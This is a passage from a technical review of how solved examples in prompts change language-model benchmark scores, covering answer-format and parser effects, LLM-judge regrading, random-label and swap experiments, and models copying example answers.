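| Mistral 7B | 8.7 | 1.6 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Random examples mostly showed the models which labels existed and how to write them. Examples with deliberately wrong labels made nearly as many answers readable. Discrimination stayed near zero because improvements and losses nearly cancelled out. Of the questions that ChatGPT answered in a recognised form both times, 13.1% went from wrong to right and 10.4% from right to wrong.

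The most extreme case was TREC, a task that sorts questions by the kind of answer they require. One of its labels is "description and abstract concept", which a model is unlikely to guess. Without examples, only 9.4% of Mistral's outputs were in a recognised form and its accuracy was 6.0%. With examples, its accuracy rose to 65.1%.

The prompts without examples did not list the labels, so the researchers also tried adding the list to the instruction. ChatGPT's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 73.6% with the list alone, compared with 72.9% with examples alone and 73.4% with both. Results for GPT-3.5 Instruct and Mistral were similar, although Mistral gained another three points from having both. Llama 2 did better with the examples (73.9%) than with the list (63.2%). For the other three models, a sentence naming the labels raised accuracy about as much as five solved examples, and such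 a sentence can't teach the task or reveal a pattern.

Similar examples raised discrimination, while the share of readable answers hardly changed. Some of that gain is probably copying, because an example that resembles the test question often has the same label, and a model can answer correctly by repeating that label. When Long and colleagues allowed only similar examples with a different label from the test question, discrimination became negative for all four models and fell to −16.5 points for Llama 2. A discrimination gain can therefore include both a demonstration effect and a pattern effect.

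The formulas also don't separate format from discrimination cleanly. In the invented test, seven of the ten answers that became recognisable were right, and all seven count as format gain. But suppose a person reads the ten original answers and finds that only four meant the right label. Then at least three of the seven became right because the answer itself changed, and those three points belong with discrimination. Tolerant grading avoids this mistake by giving credit for the four answers that were already right. But answers outside the label set usually contain no permitted label to recover, so even tolerant grading leaves the label-space gain in the score.

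The three published gains should add up to the total change in accuracy, but for ChatGPT on two paraphrase tasks they fall short by 13 and 18 points. The ChatGPT averages are therefore approximate, though label space and format contribute more than discrimination in the other three models too.

Examples can also raise scores through style when no parser is involved. Researchers had GPT-3.5 Instruct summarise chat conversations and scored each summary by its word overlap with a reference. Five examples raised the score from 26.4 to 32.3, but the same examples with their summaries rewritten in formal language raised it only to 27.6. Most of the gain seems to have come from matching the references' casual style.

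### Comparing accuracy with the parse rate

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested the link between format and accuracy on four open models from 2024. Each question appeared in five wrappers, which are templates that change the text around a question and the required form of the answer. One wrapper asked for the answer alone, one for a JSON object, and one for reasoning followed by a final answer line. The other two asked for labelled fields, one with markers for the beginning and end of the answer and one without. Each model answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks, five times per wrapper, for a total of 140,000 outputs.

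Mehta defines two indices for each model and task. The Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) is the highest accuracy across wrappers minus the lowest. The Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) is the same difference for the parse rate, the share of outputs in which the parser finds an answer. The table gives their averages over the seven tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | FSI (accuracy) | PSI (parse rate) |
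|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4 did worst with JSON. The instruction forbade markdown, but 85.3% of Phi-4's outputs began with the markdown marker for a code block. The parser could read only 2.8% of the outputs, so the measured accuracy of 0.7% is almost no evidence of whether Phi-4 could answer the questions.

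Accuracy and parse rate had a correlation of 0.825 across the 140 combinations of model, task and wrapper. Mehta also fitted a regression that controlled for model, task and wrapper, and found that a 10-point higher parse rate was associated with about 8 points higher accuracy.

Some of this link is built in, because Mehta counted unreadable answers as wrong:

accuracy = parse rate × accuracy among readable answers

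If a model got 82% of its readable answers right in every wrapper, 10 extra points of parse rate would add 8.2 points of accuracy. So the regression is what we would expect if the wrappers affected only readability. A more direct check is whether accuracy among readable answers stays the same across wrappers, though this can also mislead if the readable answers come mainly from easy questions.

Mehta also limited outputs to 24 tokens, which is very short for a wrapper that asks for reasoning first. The limit probably made some answers unreadable by cutting them off, and a longer one might have reduced both indices. Qwen's result is easier to interpret because nearly the same share of its answers was readable in every wrapper, and its accuracy hardly changed.

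### Regrading with a language model

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from the grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instruction, the option labels and the request for an answer. They compared the usual scoring with a language-model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

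On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates with the usual scoring, and the standard deviation was 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which must be an error, since 12 scores with that standard deviation can't span more than about 2.5 points. For the four open models, the average correlation between the model rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge.

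On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual scoring ranked the probabilities of the options, while the judge read written answers. The researchers therefore changed both how the model answered and how they graded it, so the ARC-Challenge result can't show how much of the improvement came from the judge. Neither way of answering is always steadier. Seleznyov and colleagues had found the opposite pattern for Gemma 2 9B, whose scores were much steadier with option probabilities than with written answers.

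Two of the other benchmarks allow a fairer comparison because both graders marked written answers. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the usual grader measures word overlap with a reference answer. The average correlation between rankings was 0.59 with that grader and 0.87 with the judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the usual grader already recognises equivalent expressions, and the correlation was 0.96 with either grader, so a judge is unnecessary where a good parser can be written.

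*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, also supports regrading. A parser that searched for fixed patterns ranked Gemma 3 27B above Qwen 3 32B on MMLU, but human graders and a language-model judge both ranked Qwen higher. The parser had trouble with formatting differences such as bold or boxed answers.

Some answers still change with the prompt template when people do the grading. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Across the six benchmarks, 73% of questions got the same verdict under every template. For Gemma 2 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, the share was 52%. So on almost half of those questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, even though the model's settings removed random variation. These changes can cancel out in the total,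 so calling prompt sensitivity an artefact is much more accurate for average scores than for answers to individual questions.

A lenient judge might also reduce the measured sensitivity. It sees the correct answer, and might accept a response that hedges between two options or mentions the right one in passing. Hua and colleagues report close agreement between the judge and their human graders, which makes widespread leniency unlikely in their study. But a judge's verdicts may also depend on its own prompt, and *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for this dependence, argues that evaluators should measure it instead of assuming it is small. The choice of judge can matter too. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, most results barely changed, but the standard deviation for Gemini's own answers fell from 2.0 points to 0.5.

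Even a perfect judge can't remove a pattern effect or a demonstration effect from the scores. If the shirt example leads one model to copy 50 and teaches another to reach 120, the judge will correctly mark the first answer wrong and the second right, but the example will still have changed both scores. Hua and colleagues varied instructions and layout, so their results don't show that solved examples are harmless.

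### Frontier models and the linguistics olympiad

Format problems persist in stronger models. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave leading models the individual problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, where contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a small set of data. The five problems contained 14 tasks, most of which required a list of answers. The automatic grader compared each item with the reference answer in the same position, so one missing line could cause every later item to be marked wrong. The score was the geometric mean of the exact-match rate and a measure of character overlap.

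The researchers first scored the raw outputs, then applied a tolerant parser that made small repairs such as stripping markdown and removing item labels.

| Model | Tasks in the expected line format, raw | Raw score | Score after tolerant parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.9% | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.9% | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.9% | 45.2 | 45.2 |
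| GLM-5.2 | 71.4% | 30.5 | 45.0 |

The format rate poorly predicted how many points a model lost to strict parsing. Claude Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol both used the expected line format in 13 of 14 tasks, but tolerant parsing raised Claude's score by 14 points and left GPT's unchanged. One task can account for only 7 or 8 points of the exact-match rate, and Claude's rose by 15, so the parser must also have repaired answers that already had the right line format.

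The repairs also moved GPT-5.6 Sol from ahead of Gemini to behind it. The researchers sent the two leading models to the olympiad's human jury, so on the raw scores GPT would have taken Gemini's place. The jury gave Claude 79.5 points, above the gold-medal threshold of 70. The jury also marked explanations, so its score isn't a direct check on the 75.1, but it does suggest that 61.0 was too low.

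There were only 14 tasks, so these gains may not be typical of the models, and another run could produce different errors. The gains are still large enough to distort a test of format examples. If the researchers had added an example of the answer list and Claude had gained 14 points, the example could easily have appeared to improve Claude's linguistic reasoning.

More tolerant parsing doesn't always change the conclusions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved the extraction of Korean answers after many had failed to parse, and the rankings by category stayed nearly the same. The outputs that still failed contained irrelevant explanations, repeated options or no answer, so marking them wrong was reasonable.

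### When the parser extracts the wrong answer

All these methods depend on the parser being right when it finds an answer. If it extracts something the model didn't mean, the score is wrong even though the parse rate can be high. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, audited the grading code of eight benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. One benchmark asks whether an industrial part is defective. When its parser finds no option letter, it chooses the option whose spelling is closest to the response. A model that wrote "The object is a nail" therefore got credit for answering "Yes".

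For two models that often failed to give a letter, this rule produced scores 21 and 22 points higher than marking unreadable answers wrong. Human readers checked 110 of the responses without a letter and found that the model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, but the rule had marked 72% correct. Marking them all wrong would also have been unfair, since 17% stated the correct option in words.

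Such fallback rules don't affect all models equally. *ABCD* (2026) used a series of search patterns to extract answers, based on those of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and picked a random answer if every pattern failed. The main pattern worked on more than 95% of outputs for most models but on only 70% to 80% for two DeepSeek models, whose scores therefore depended more on the fallbacks.

A parser can also choose the wrong part of a readable response. Hasan and Lwowski tested a reasoning model that gave a readable answer every time but often repeated the list of options in its reasoning. It scored 78.4% when the parser kept the last matching letter and 68.9% when it kept the first. Both versions were in the benchmark's released code. Parsers can misread numbers too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a parser for multilingual maths problems that treats every full stop as a decimal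 point and drops the zeros after it. It would turn the German 1.000, which means one thousand, into 1.

Dropping unreadable answers from the calculation can inflate a model's score. On one task in the audit by Berriche and colleagues, only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 answers were readable, and both were right. The benchmark's rule excluded the other 998, so the model scored 100%. Counting them as wrong would have given 0.2%. Unreadable answers tend to be more common on difficult material. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, the parser failed on 0.1% of Llama 3 8B's answers to ARC-Challenge and 25.2% of its answers to the harder GPQA. If the same holds within a benchmark, leaving out unreadable answers removes mostly hard questions and raises the score.

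Hasan and Lwowski recommend reporting how often the parser fails, which part of the response it reads, and the scores under at least two grading rules. Someone also has to compare the extracted answers with the outputs. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) did this for 500 responses, sampled across tasks and model families, and found a false positive rate of 0.9%. An evaluator checking format examples should sample outputs from the prompts with and without them, since a parser that works well on answers written like the examples may do worse on the others.

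## Experiments that replace the examples

Regrading removes the effect of parsing, but any remaining gain could come from help with the task or from copying. To tell these apart, researchers keep the layout of the examples and change their content. The basic experiment, a swap test, compares a model's scores with two example sets that show the same answer format. If the scores differ by more than chance, the format can't fully explain the gain, because both sets show it. The smallest swap uses other examples from the same source, and the largest removes almost everything except the layout.

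### Other examples from the same source

Liang and colleagues ran their evaluations three times, each time with a new random draw of examples from the task's training data. Within a run, every question came with the same examples, usually five, so an unlucky draw would affect the whole run. The GPT-3 researchers had instead drawn new examples for each question, which let lucky and unlucky draws average out over the benchmark.

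For most models, it made little difference which examples were drawn. Liang and colleagues measured the gap between each model's best and worst score on each task across three draws, and the median gap was below 3 points for 24 of 28 models. The expected gap with three draws is about 1.7 standard deviations, so a 3-point gap corresponds to a standard deviation of just under 2 points.

The choice of examples mattered far more on some tasks. The median gap was 17.3 F1 points on a version of NaturalQuestions that asks the model to answer a question from a supplied passage. F1 measures word overlap with a reference answer. Davinci, the original GPT-3 model, scored 37.6, 61.1 and 63.6 with the three sets of examples. An evaluator who had drawn only the first set would have judged the model to be much weaker.

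The scores don't show what was wrong with that set. F1 penalises extra words, so examples with unusually long answers could have lowered the score by encouraging long answers, even if the model understood the passages equally well with every set.

Liang and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 0 to 16, leaving out the commercial models. Every model improved clearly with one example, in some cases from an accuracy of 0%, but further examples brought no consistent benefit. We would expect this pattern if the examples mainly show what kind of answer to give, since one is often enough for that. The exception was a news summarisation task, where almost all the models did better with no example. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's reference summaries were poor and misled the models about things such as length.

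### Wrong labels, unrelated sentences and random words

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) altered the examples themselves. They distinguish four aspects of an example set: whether each input has its correct label, what kind of text the inputs are, which labels appear, and whether inputs are paired with labels. They call the last aspect the format, a narrower meaning than usual.

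"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt normally had 16 examples. Every model was scored with both a direct method, which picks the most probable label given the text, and a channel method, which picks the label that makes the text most probable. Both methods choose only among the permitted labels, so none of the differences in score can come from errors in parsing the model's output.

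The table shows the main variants, using the paper's illustrations from a dataset of financial news.

| Variant | Illustration | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct examples | "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price." → neutral | – |
| Random labels | The same sentence → negative | 0 to 5 |
| Unrelated sentences with random labels | "Colour-printed lithograph. Very good condition." → neutral | A further 3 to 16, with one exception |
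| Random words as labels | The financial sentence → wave | A further 5 to 16 (direct) or 0 to 2 (channel) |
| Sentences without labels, or labels without sentences | The financial sentence alone | About as bad as no examples, or worse |

Random labels lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The small drop was surprising because correct labels are essential when a model is trained on examples in the ordinary way. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned during training what, for example, a positive sentence looks like, and that the examples mostly helped them identify the task.

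Correct sentences without labels did not help (last row of the table), but much cruder examples did if they still paired each sentence with a label. One of the models, MetaICL, had extra training in using examples. When the researchers gave it unrelated sentences with random labels and used the direct method, it kept 95% of its gain from examples in classification and 82% in multiple choice.

The result for random labels needs some qualification because some random labels are correct. In a task with two labels, about half will be. Min and colleagues also tested examples whose labels were all wrong. Scores were still higher than with no examples, and three of the four combinations of model and task type kept at least 92% of the gain. In the fourth, GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10 points.

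Part of the apparent benefit of correct labels was a pattern effect, because the random labels also changed how often each label appeared. If most sentences in a dataset are neutral, drawing the three labels equally often misrepresents how common each one is. When the researchers drew random labels in the dataset's real proportions, the drop in score caused by random labels shrank from 1.9 to 1.3 points for MetaICL and from 5.0 to 3.5 for GPT-J, both with the channel method.

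The prompts were also very bare. For a dataset of hateful tweets, the standard prompt was a tweet, a line break and a label, with no instruction, so without examples nothing in it explained the task. Replacing these prompts with fuller, handwritten ones didn't change the finding about random labels. But a current benchmark prompt usually explains the task and lists the options, which leaves less for the examples to add. In experiments by Long and colleagues, a list of the labels helped three of four models about as much as five solved examples did.

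*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a direct reply, re-examined the random-label experiments and found that models were not consistently insensitive to labels across settings. In a later version of their paper, Min and colleagues acknowledge the reply's finding that deliberately wrong labels substantially lower classification scores. They also note exceptions to their average results, the largest being a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on the financial news dataset.

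Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) helped explain the disagreement by separating task recognition from task learning. A model that recognises a familiar task can do it even when the example labels are random. To test learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model had to learn what the symbols meant from the examples. Even small models could recognise tasks, while the ability to learn them grew with model size and the number of examples. Results from small, early models may therefore understate how much a larger model learns from the content of its examples.

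A random-label test measures only how much the correct pairing of inputs and labels contributes to the score. Even if the score hardly falls, the examples may still have helped by showing the model which labels exist or what kind of text to expect.

### Examples that show only the format

A stricter test uses examples that don't help with the subject. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tried this on MMLU with 11 open models in *When Benchmarks are Targets*. They scored the probabilities of the answer letters, so again there were no unreadable answers.

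The researchers replaced the usual five examples in two ways. In one test, they used multiple-choice questions written by GPT-4 that any chatbot should be able to answer, typically about the language or text of the question. They made three versions and checked that the models could answer them. In the other test, they used ordinary MMLU examples from an unrelated subject. They avoided pairing closely related subjects, such as college mathematics examples with high-school mathematics questions.

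Alzahrani and colleagues were mainly interested in leaderboards, and they concluded that neither change altered the rankings drastically. They were right, since no version of either test reversed the order of more than three of the 55 pairs among the eleven models. But the accuracy figures in the paper's appendix show an effect that is not visible in the rankings. The table combines these figures, averaging the three trivial versions and the two prompts used with unrelated subjects.

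| Model | No examples | Trivial | Unrelated subject | Same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 54.5 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
| Yi 6B | 61.1 | 60.3 | 61.3 | 63.2 |
| Yi 34B | 73.4 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 | 62.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 53.5 | 50.9 | 51.9 | 54.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.8 | 43.6 | 44.1 | 45.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 46.4 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 47.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.1 | 52.2 | 52.8 | 55.1 |
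| Llama 2 13B Chat | 53.1 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 53.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.4 | 65.3 | 66.2 | 68.8 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 61.1 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Average | 56.5 | 56.0 | 56.8 | 58.8 |

Same-subject examples raised every model's score, by 2.2 points on average. Examples from an unrelated subject raised the average by only about 0.3, and trivial examples lowered it by 0.6. So nearly all the benefit of MMLU's five examples came from using the right subject. The rankings barely changed because the models gained similar amounts.

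When the examples came from another subject, only Llama 2 7B scored about halfway between its zero-shot and five-shot results. The other base models kept at most a little more than a quarter of the five-shot gain. The paper nevertheless puts the base models about halfway and infers that they use examples for both format and knowledge.

It is less clear what the same-subject examples contributed. They probably didn't help just by revealing the topic, because the instruction already named the subject, and removing the name changed scores by at most 0.6 points. They may have shown the models how to approach the questions or helped them recall relevant knowledge. In some subjects, the models may also have gained by choosing the examples' most common answer letter more often. Four of the five examples for high-school statistics have the answer D, and so do 47% of the test questions. Professional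 medicine is similar. But four of the five examples for elementary mathematics have the answer B, which is right for only 26% of the test questions, so this can't be a general explanation.

Trivial examples aren't a perfectly neutral control either. They lowered Mistral 7B Instruct's score by between 2.3 and 2.9 points and raised Llama 2 7B's by between 1.0 and 2.7. An evaluator who compared same-subject examples only with trivial ones would find a difference of 2.8 points, some of it because the trivial examples lowered the score. The 2.0-point difference between same-subject and unrelated examples is a better estimate of what subject content adds, since both sets are real exam questions.

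A two-point effect is modest, and these models are from 2023. But it would matter if an evaluator compared a five-shot score with a zero-shot one and described the examples as a formatting aid.

### Correct examples that mislead

*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, May 2026) showed that correct examples can also lower a score. In one task, models labelled sentences about films as positive or negative. The prompt had 32 examples, each with an instruction naming the task and the two permitted labels. The software restricted the models' output to those two labels, which again rules out a parsing effect.

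The researchers edited the example sentences to reverse their meaning and changed the labels to match, so every edited example was still correct. For instance, a positive example beginning "I can say" and ending "this film is wonderful" became a negative one beginning "I can't say". As a control, they replaced the sentences with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east." The table gives accuracy on the original test sentences when all 32 examples were of the same kind, averaged over 100 random runs.

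| Model | No examples | Original examples | Neutral facts | Edited examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 85.6 | 56.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 95.1 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

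Replacing the examples with neutral facts lowered scores only a little, except for Llama 2 7B. By contrast, in the experiments by Min and colleagues, unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by several points. The explicit instruction may explain part of the difference, since a model that is told the task needs sensible examples less.

The edited examples did far more harm to the smaller models, even though they were about films and had the right labels. A plausible reason is that these models copy the label of the most similar example. A test sentence that praises a film looks very much like an edited example with "can't" in it, which is labelled negative, so a model that copies this label will get the test sentence wrong. Replacing a small share of the examples did less harm when the researchers reduced the similarity between the original and edited sentences, which fits this explanation.

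They also ran the test in reverse, with edited test sentences. Llama 2 7B got 93.6% of these right without examples, 48.0% with the original examples and 88.7% with the edited examples. Qwen2.5 32B got 79.1% right without examples, 37.3% with the original examples and 99.2% with the edited examples. So the original examples also lowered accuracy by more than 40 points in both models, because the test sentences were phrased differently from them.

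Examples that matched the test sentences didn't raise every model's score. Qwen3.5 2B scored 58.2% on the edited sentences without examples, 39.2% with original examples and 15.8% with edited ones. Guessing would give about 50% if the two labels were equally common, so at 15.8% the model must have been choosing the wrong label systematically. Similarity between the examples and the test sentences doesn't explain this on its own. Qiu and colleagues propose more broadly that examples change a model's assumptions about what kind of input to expect and which features matter. They call this account an abstraction and don't claim it describes the full mechanism.

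These are close to worst-case results. The sentences come from a benchmark designed to mislead models, and the large losses appeared only when most of the examples were edited. With a quarter of them edited, Llama 2 7B still scored 98.5%. But a benchmark could produce a milder version of the same problem if its examples all came from one source and its test questions from another.

### Worked solutions and strong models

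An example that includes a worked solution gives the model more to copy and learn from. Min and colleagues describe an early study by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) that altered the reasoning in such examples. Using the reasoning from a different example significantly lowered performance, but using wrong equations lowered it less than expected. In those experiments, the relevance of the reasoning to the question mattered more than the accuracy of its details.

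Cheng and colleagues asked whether worked solutions still help newer models with mathematics. Their first replacement experiment used GSM8K, before they had corrected the grading. They masked the examples in stages:

1. They replaced each question with "xxx".
2. They also replaced the solution, but kept the closing phrase "So the answer is".
3. They replaced everything, including that phrase.

Accuracy fell at each stage of masking. The closing phrase alone still helped somewhat, and with everything masked, scores returned to about the zero-shot level. The advantage of the unmasked examples disappeared with correct grading, so they must have helped mainly by getting the models to end with a number the parser could find.

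With the grading corrected, they then looked for better examples by trying seven ways of choosing eight from the training data, including picking the most complex solutions and the most similar questions. For the stronger models, the resulting scores were mostly equal to or below zero-shot scores. On the harder MATH problems, nearly every selection method did worse than zero-shot prompting, regardless of the number of examples.

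Solutions written by stronger models helped a little. The researchers had Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1 write new solutions for the examples. Models generally scored higher with these than with the standard solutions, and in a few cases higher than with no examples. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B beat its zero-shot score on MATH when given six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max. But there was little sign that a model could learn a stronger model's way of reasoning from the prompt.

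In a last set of replacements, Cheng and colleagues damaged the example solutions by replacing half the tokens with "XXX", shuffling the words, or replacing every word. Accuracy usually changed little for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples. They support this with attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives each earlier part of the prompt when generating a token. In the maps for Qwen2.5 7B, the examples received little attention.

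The results better support the claim that the examples changed many individual answers without raising the total score than the claim that the models ignored the examples. The models always chose the most probable next token, so they should have given the same answers in both conditions if the examples had no influence. Yet Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K questions right in one condition and wrong in the other, and Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar pattern.

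The finding also doesn't extend to every kind of reasoning. Qiu and colleagues tested logic puzzles from the ProverQA benchmark, in which the model decides from a list of facts whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. Each of the eight examples included the facts, step-by-step reasoning and an answer in JSON. In the altered versions, the researchers added distracting facts and shuffled the order, but left the reasoning and answer unchanged. The table gives accuracy on the hardest puzzles, averaged over five runs for the prompts with examples.

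| Model | No examples | Original examples | All examples altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

Qwen2.5 72B gained 16 points from examples here, although Cheng and colleagues had found almost no benefit for the same model in mathematics. Whether a model can do without examples therefore depends on the task. Mathematics problems with written solutions are very common in training data, so a model may already have learned how to set out its work. The training data may contain far fewer logic puzzles in this style.

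The altered examples kept the JSON layout of the originals, so format can't easily explain the 3.7 points that Qwen2.5 72B lost when they were used. The remaining 12 points of the gain could come from the layout or the reasoning, because the altered examples still showed both.

Parsing could also account for some of the gain. When the parser found no JSON, it fell back on the first character that looked like an option letter, which could easily be the wrong one. Comparing parse rates with and without examples would show how often this happened. Another useful test would keep the JSON and remove the reasoning.

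The two newest models in the table gained much less from examples. With examples, Qwen3.5 27B scored 5 points higher and Gemma 4 31B scored 1 point lower, and altering the examples made little further difference. The researchers ran Qwen3.5 with its thinking mode off, so its results may not apply when it reasons at length before answering.

Qiu and colleagues also altered examples of mathematics problems, by adding irrelevant numbers to the questions. They tested only Llama 2 models, and the larger ones were less affected, though not consistently. On the more complex problems, accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model but stayed about the same for the two larger ones. On simple problems, the largest model lost 6 points and the middle one lost none.

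### Which parts of an example matter

Examples help most clearly by showing a model which answers are allowed and how to write them. The benefit was large for models from 2022 and 2023, especially when the prompt had no proper instruction. It is also the easiest benefit to get without examples, since an instruction can often supply the same information.

Correct labels in the examples matter less than most people would guess, at least on average and for familiar classification and multiple-choice tasks. They matter more when the task is new to the model or when every label in the examples is wrong. Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2022 or earlier, so it is risky to assume that the content of the examples affects current models as little.

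Every experiment that varied how closely the examples resemble the test questions found that the resemblance affected scores, though not for every model. Examples on the same subject as the questions helped on MMLU, while examples with similar wording but the opposite meaning seriously hurt performance in the film experiment. An evaluator who wants examples to show only the format should therefore avoid the benchmark's own subject matter, and then check that the unrelated examples haven't lowered the score.

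Worked solutions help with mathematics mainly in older or very small models. On logic puzzles, they raised the scores of 2024 models with 70 billion parameters by about 16 points, but helped the largest open models tested in 2026 little or not at all. None of these replacement experiments includes a commercial model newer than 2022. The small gains in the newest open models suggest that examples add little for current frontier models on familiar tasks, but this is an extrapolation, and it is least reliable for unusual tasks and answer formats.

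## How examples give away answers, patterns or methods

In the crudest case, a model can copy an example's answer. It can also follow a pattern in the example answers or use a method from the examples that the evaluator never meant to teach. The evaluator's choice of examples can make all of these effects worse.

### Repeating the examples' answers

Early models often copied answers from the examples in their prompts. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on LAMA, a set of factual prompts such as "Obama was born in", with four solved examples in the prompt. The model gave one of the four example answers in 50.2% of cases, but the correct answer was among them in only 24.7%.

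"Calibrate Before Use" describes two ways in which examples can bias a model's answers. Majority-label bias favours answers that are common among the examples, and recency bias favours answers near the end of the prompt. When three positive film reviews came before one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so recency bias outweighed majority-label bias. On LAMA, the model overused the first example's answer by 8.5 percentage points and the last one's by 16.1. Reordering a single set of four reviews could change accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

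On a task with 14 topics, giving GPT-3 one example lowered its average accuracy from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9%, because the model kept repeating that example's topic.

Zhao and colleagues measured the bias by replacing the test review with "N/A". With one negative and one positive example, an unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. To correct for this, they divided each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". If the model rates a review 60% positive, the corrected scores are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the review counts as negative. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 points. Evaluators who can see the probabilities can also use "N/A" as a quick check for bias in an example set.

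In *CME-SpectrumBench*, Wong, Tennyson and colleagues (2026) ask models to extract physical quantities from simulated noisy experimental spectra. Almost every question includes three example spectra with their answers. In one question, the examples have Fermi energies (an energy level that physicists read off the spectrum) of 2.71, 15.98 and 8.01 electronvolts, and the model must find the value for a fourth spectrum. In preliminary tests, models sometimes copied an example's answer instead of working out the new one, so the researchers made sure that no test answer overlapped with the example answers. These tests included older models that did badly, so they are weak evidence about how often the best current models copy.

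Removing the overlap stops a model from gaining marks by copying from the examples, but the model can still copy and may lose marks on problems it could have solved without them.

Benchmarks that give partial credit need a wider gap between answers. Wong and colleagues score a numerical answer x against the true value x₀ with this formula:

score = γ² / ((x − x₀)² + γ²)

For energies, γ is 0.003 electronvolts, so a copied answer that is off by that much earns half a mark, and one that is off by 0.03 electronvolts earns 0.01 of a mark.

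### Planted answers and fixed positions

The worst leak would be to include the test question itself among the examples. Alzahrani and colleagues tested this with their 11 models on MMLU. In the five-shot version, average accuracy was 92.3% when the planted answer was correct and 20.8% when it was wrong, compared with 58.8% for the normal examples. Guessing would give 25%, so the wrong answers misled the models. Larger models were not reliably protected, since Llama 2 70B scored 21.5% with wrong answers. In ordinary use, it is often sensible for a model to accept an answer supplied in the prompt, but a benchmark that leaks answers this way measures little besides whether the model does so.

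They also tested a much subtler cue by giving all five examples the same correct letter and leaving the test questions unchanged. They report that every model scored 11.6 to 27.7 points lower, and take this as a sign that models pick up subtle patterns from the examples.

That comparison is wrong because the changed prompts covered only college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts (300 questions in total), while the baselines are scores for all of MMLU. These three subjects are much harder than average for the models. The paper's appendix gives normal five-shot scores for the three subjects alone, which allow a fair comparison.

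| Model | Whole MMLU | Same three subjects | All A | All B | All C | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.8 | 41.0 | 36.7 | 41.3 | 40.7 | 41.7 |
| Yi 6B | 63.2 | 40.7 | 36.7 | 36.3 | 37.7 | 39.3 |
| Yi 34B | 76.4 | 49.3 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 50.3 | 48.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.4 | 41.0 | 34.7 | 41.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 54.0 | 36.0 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 30.7 | 35.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 33.3 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 34.3 |
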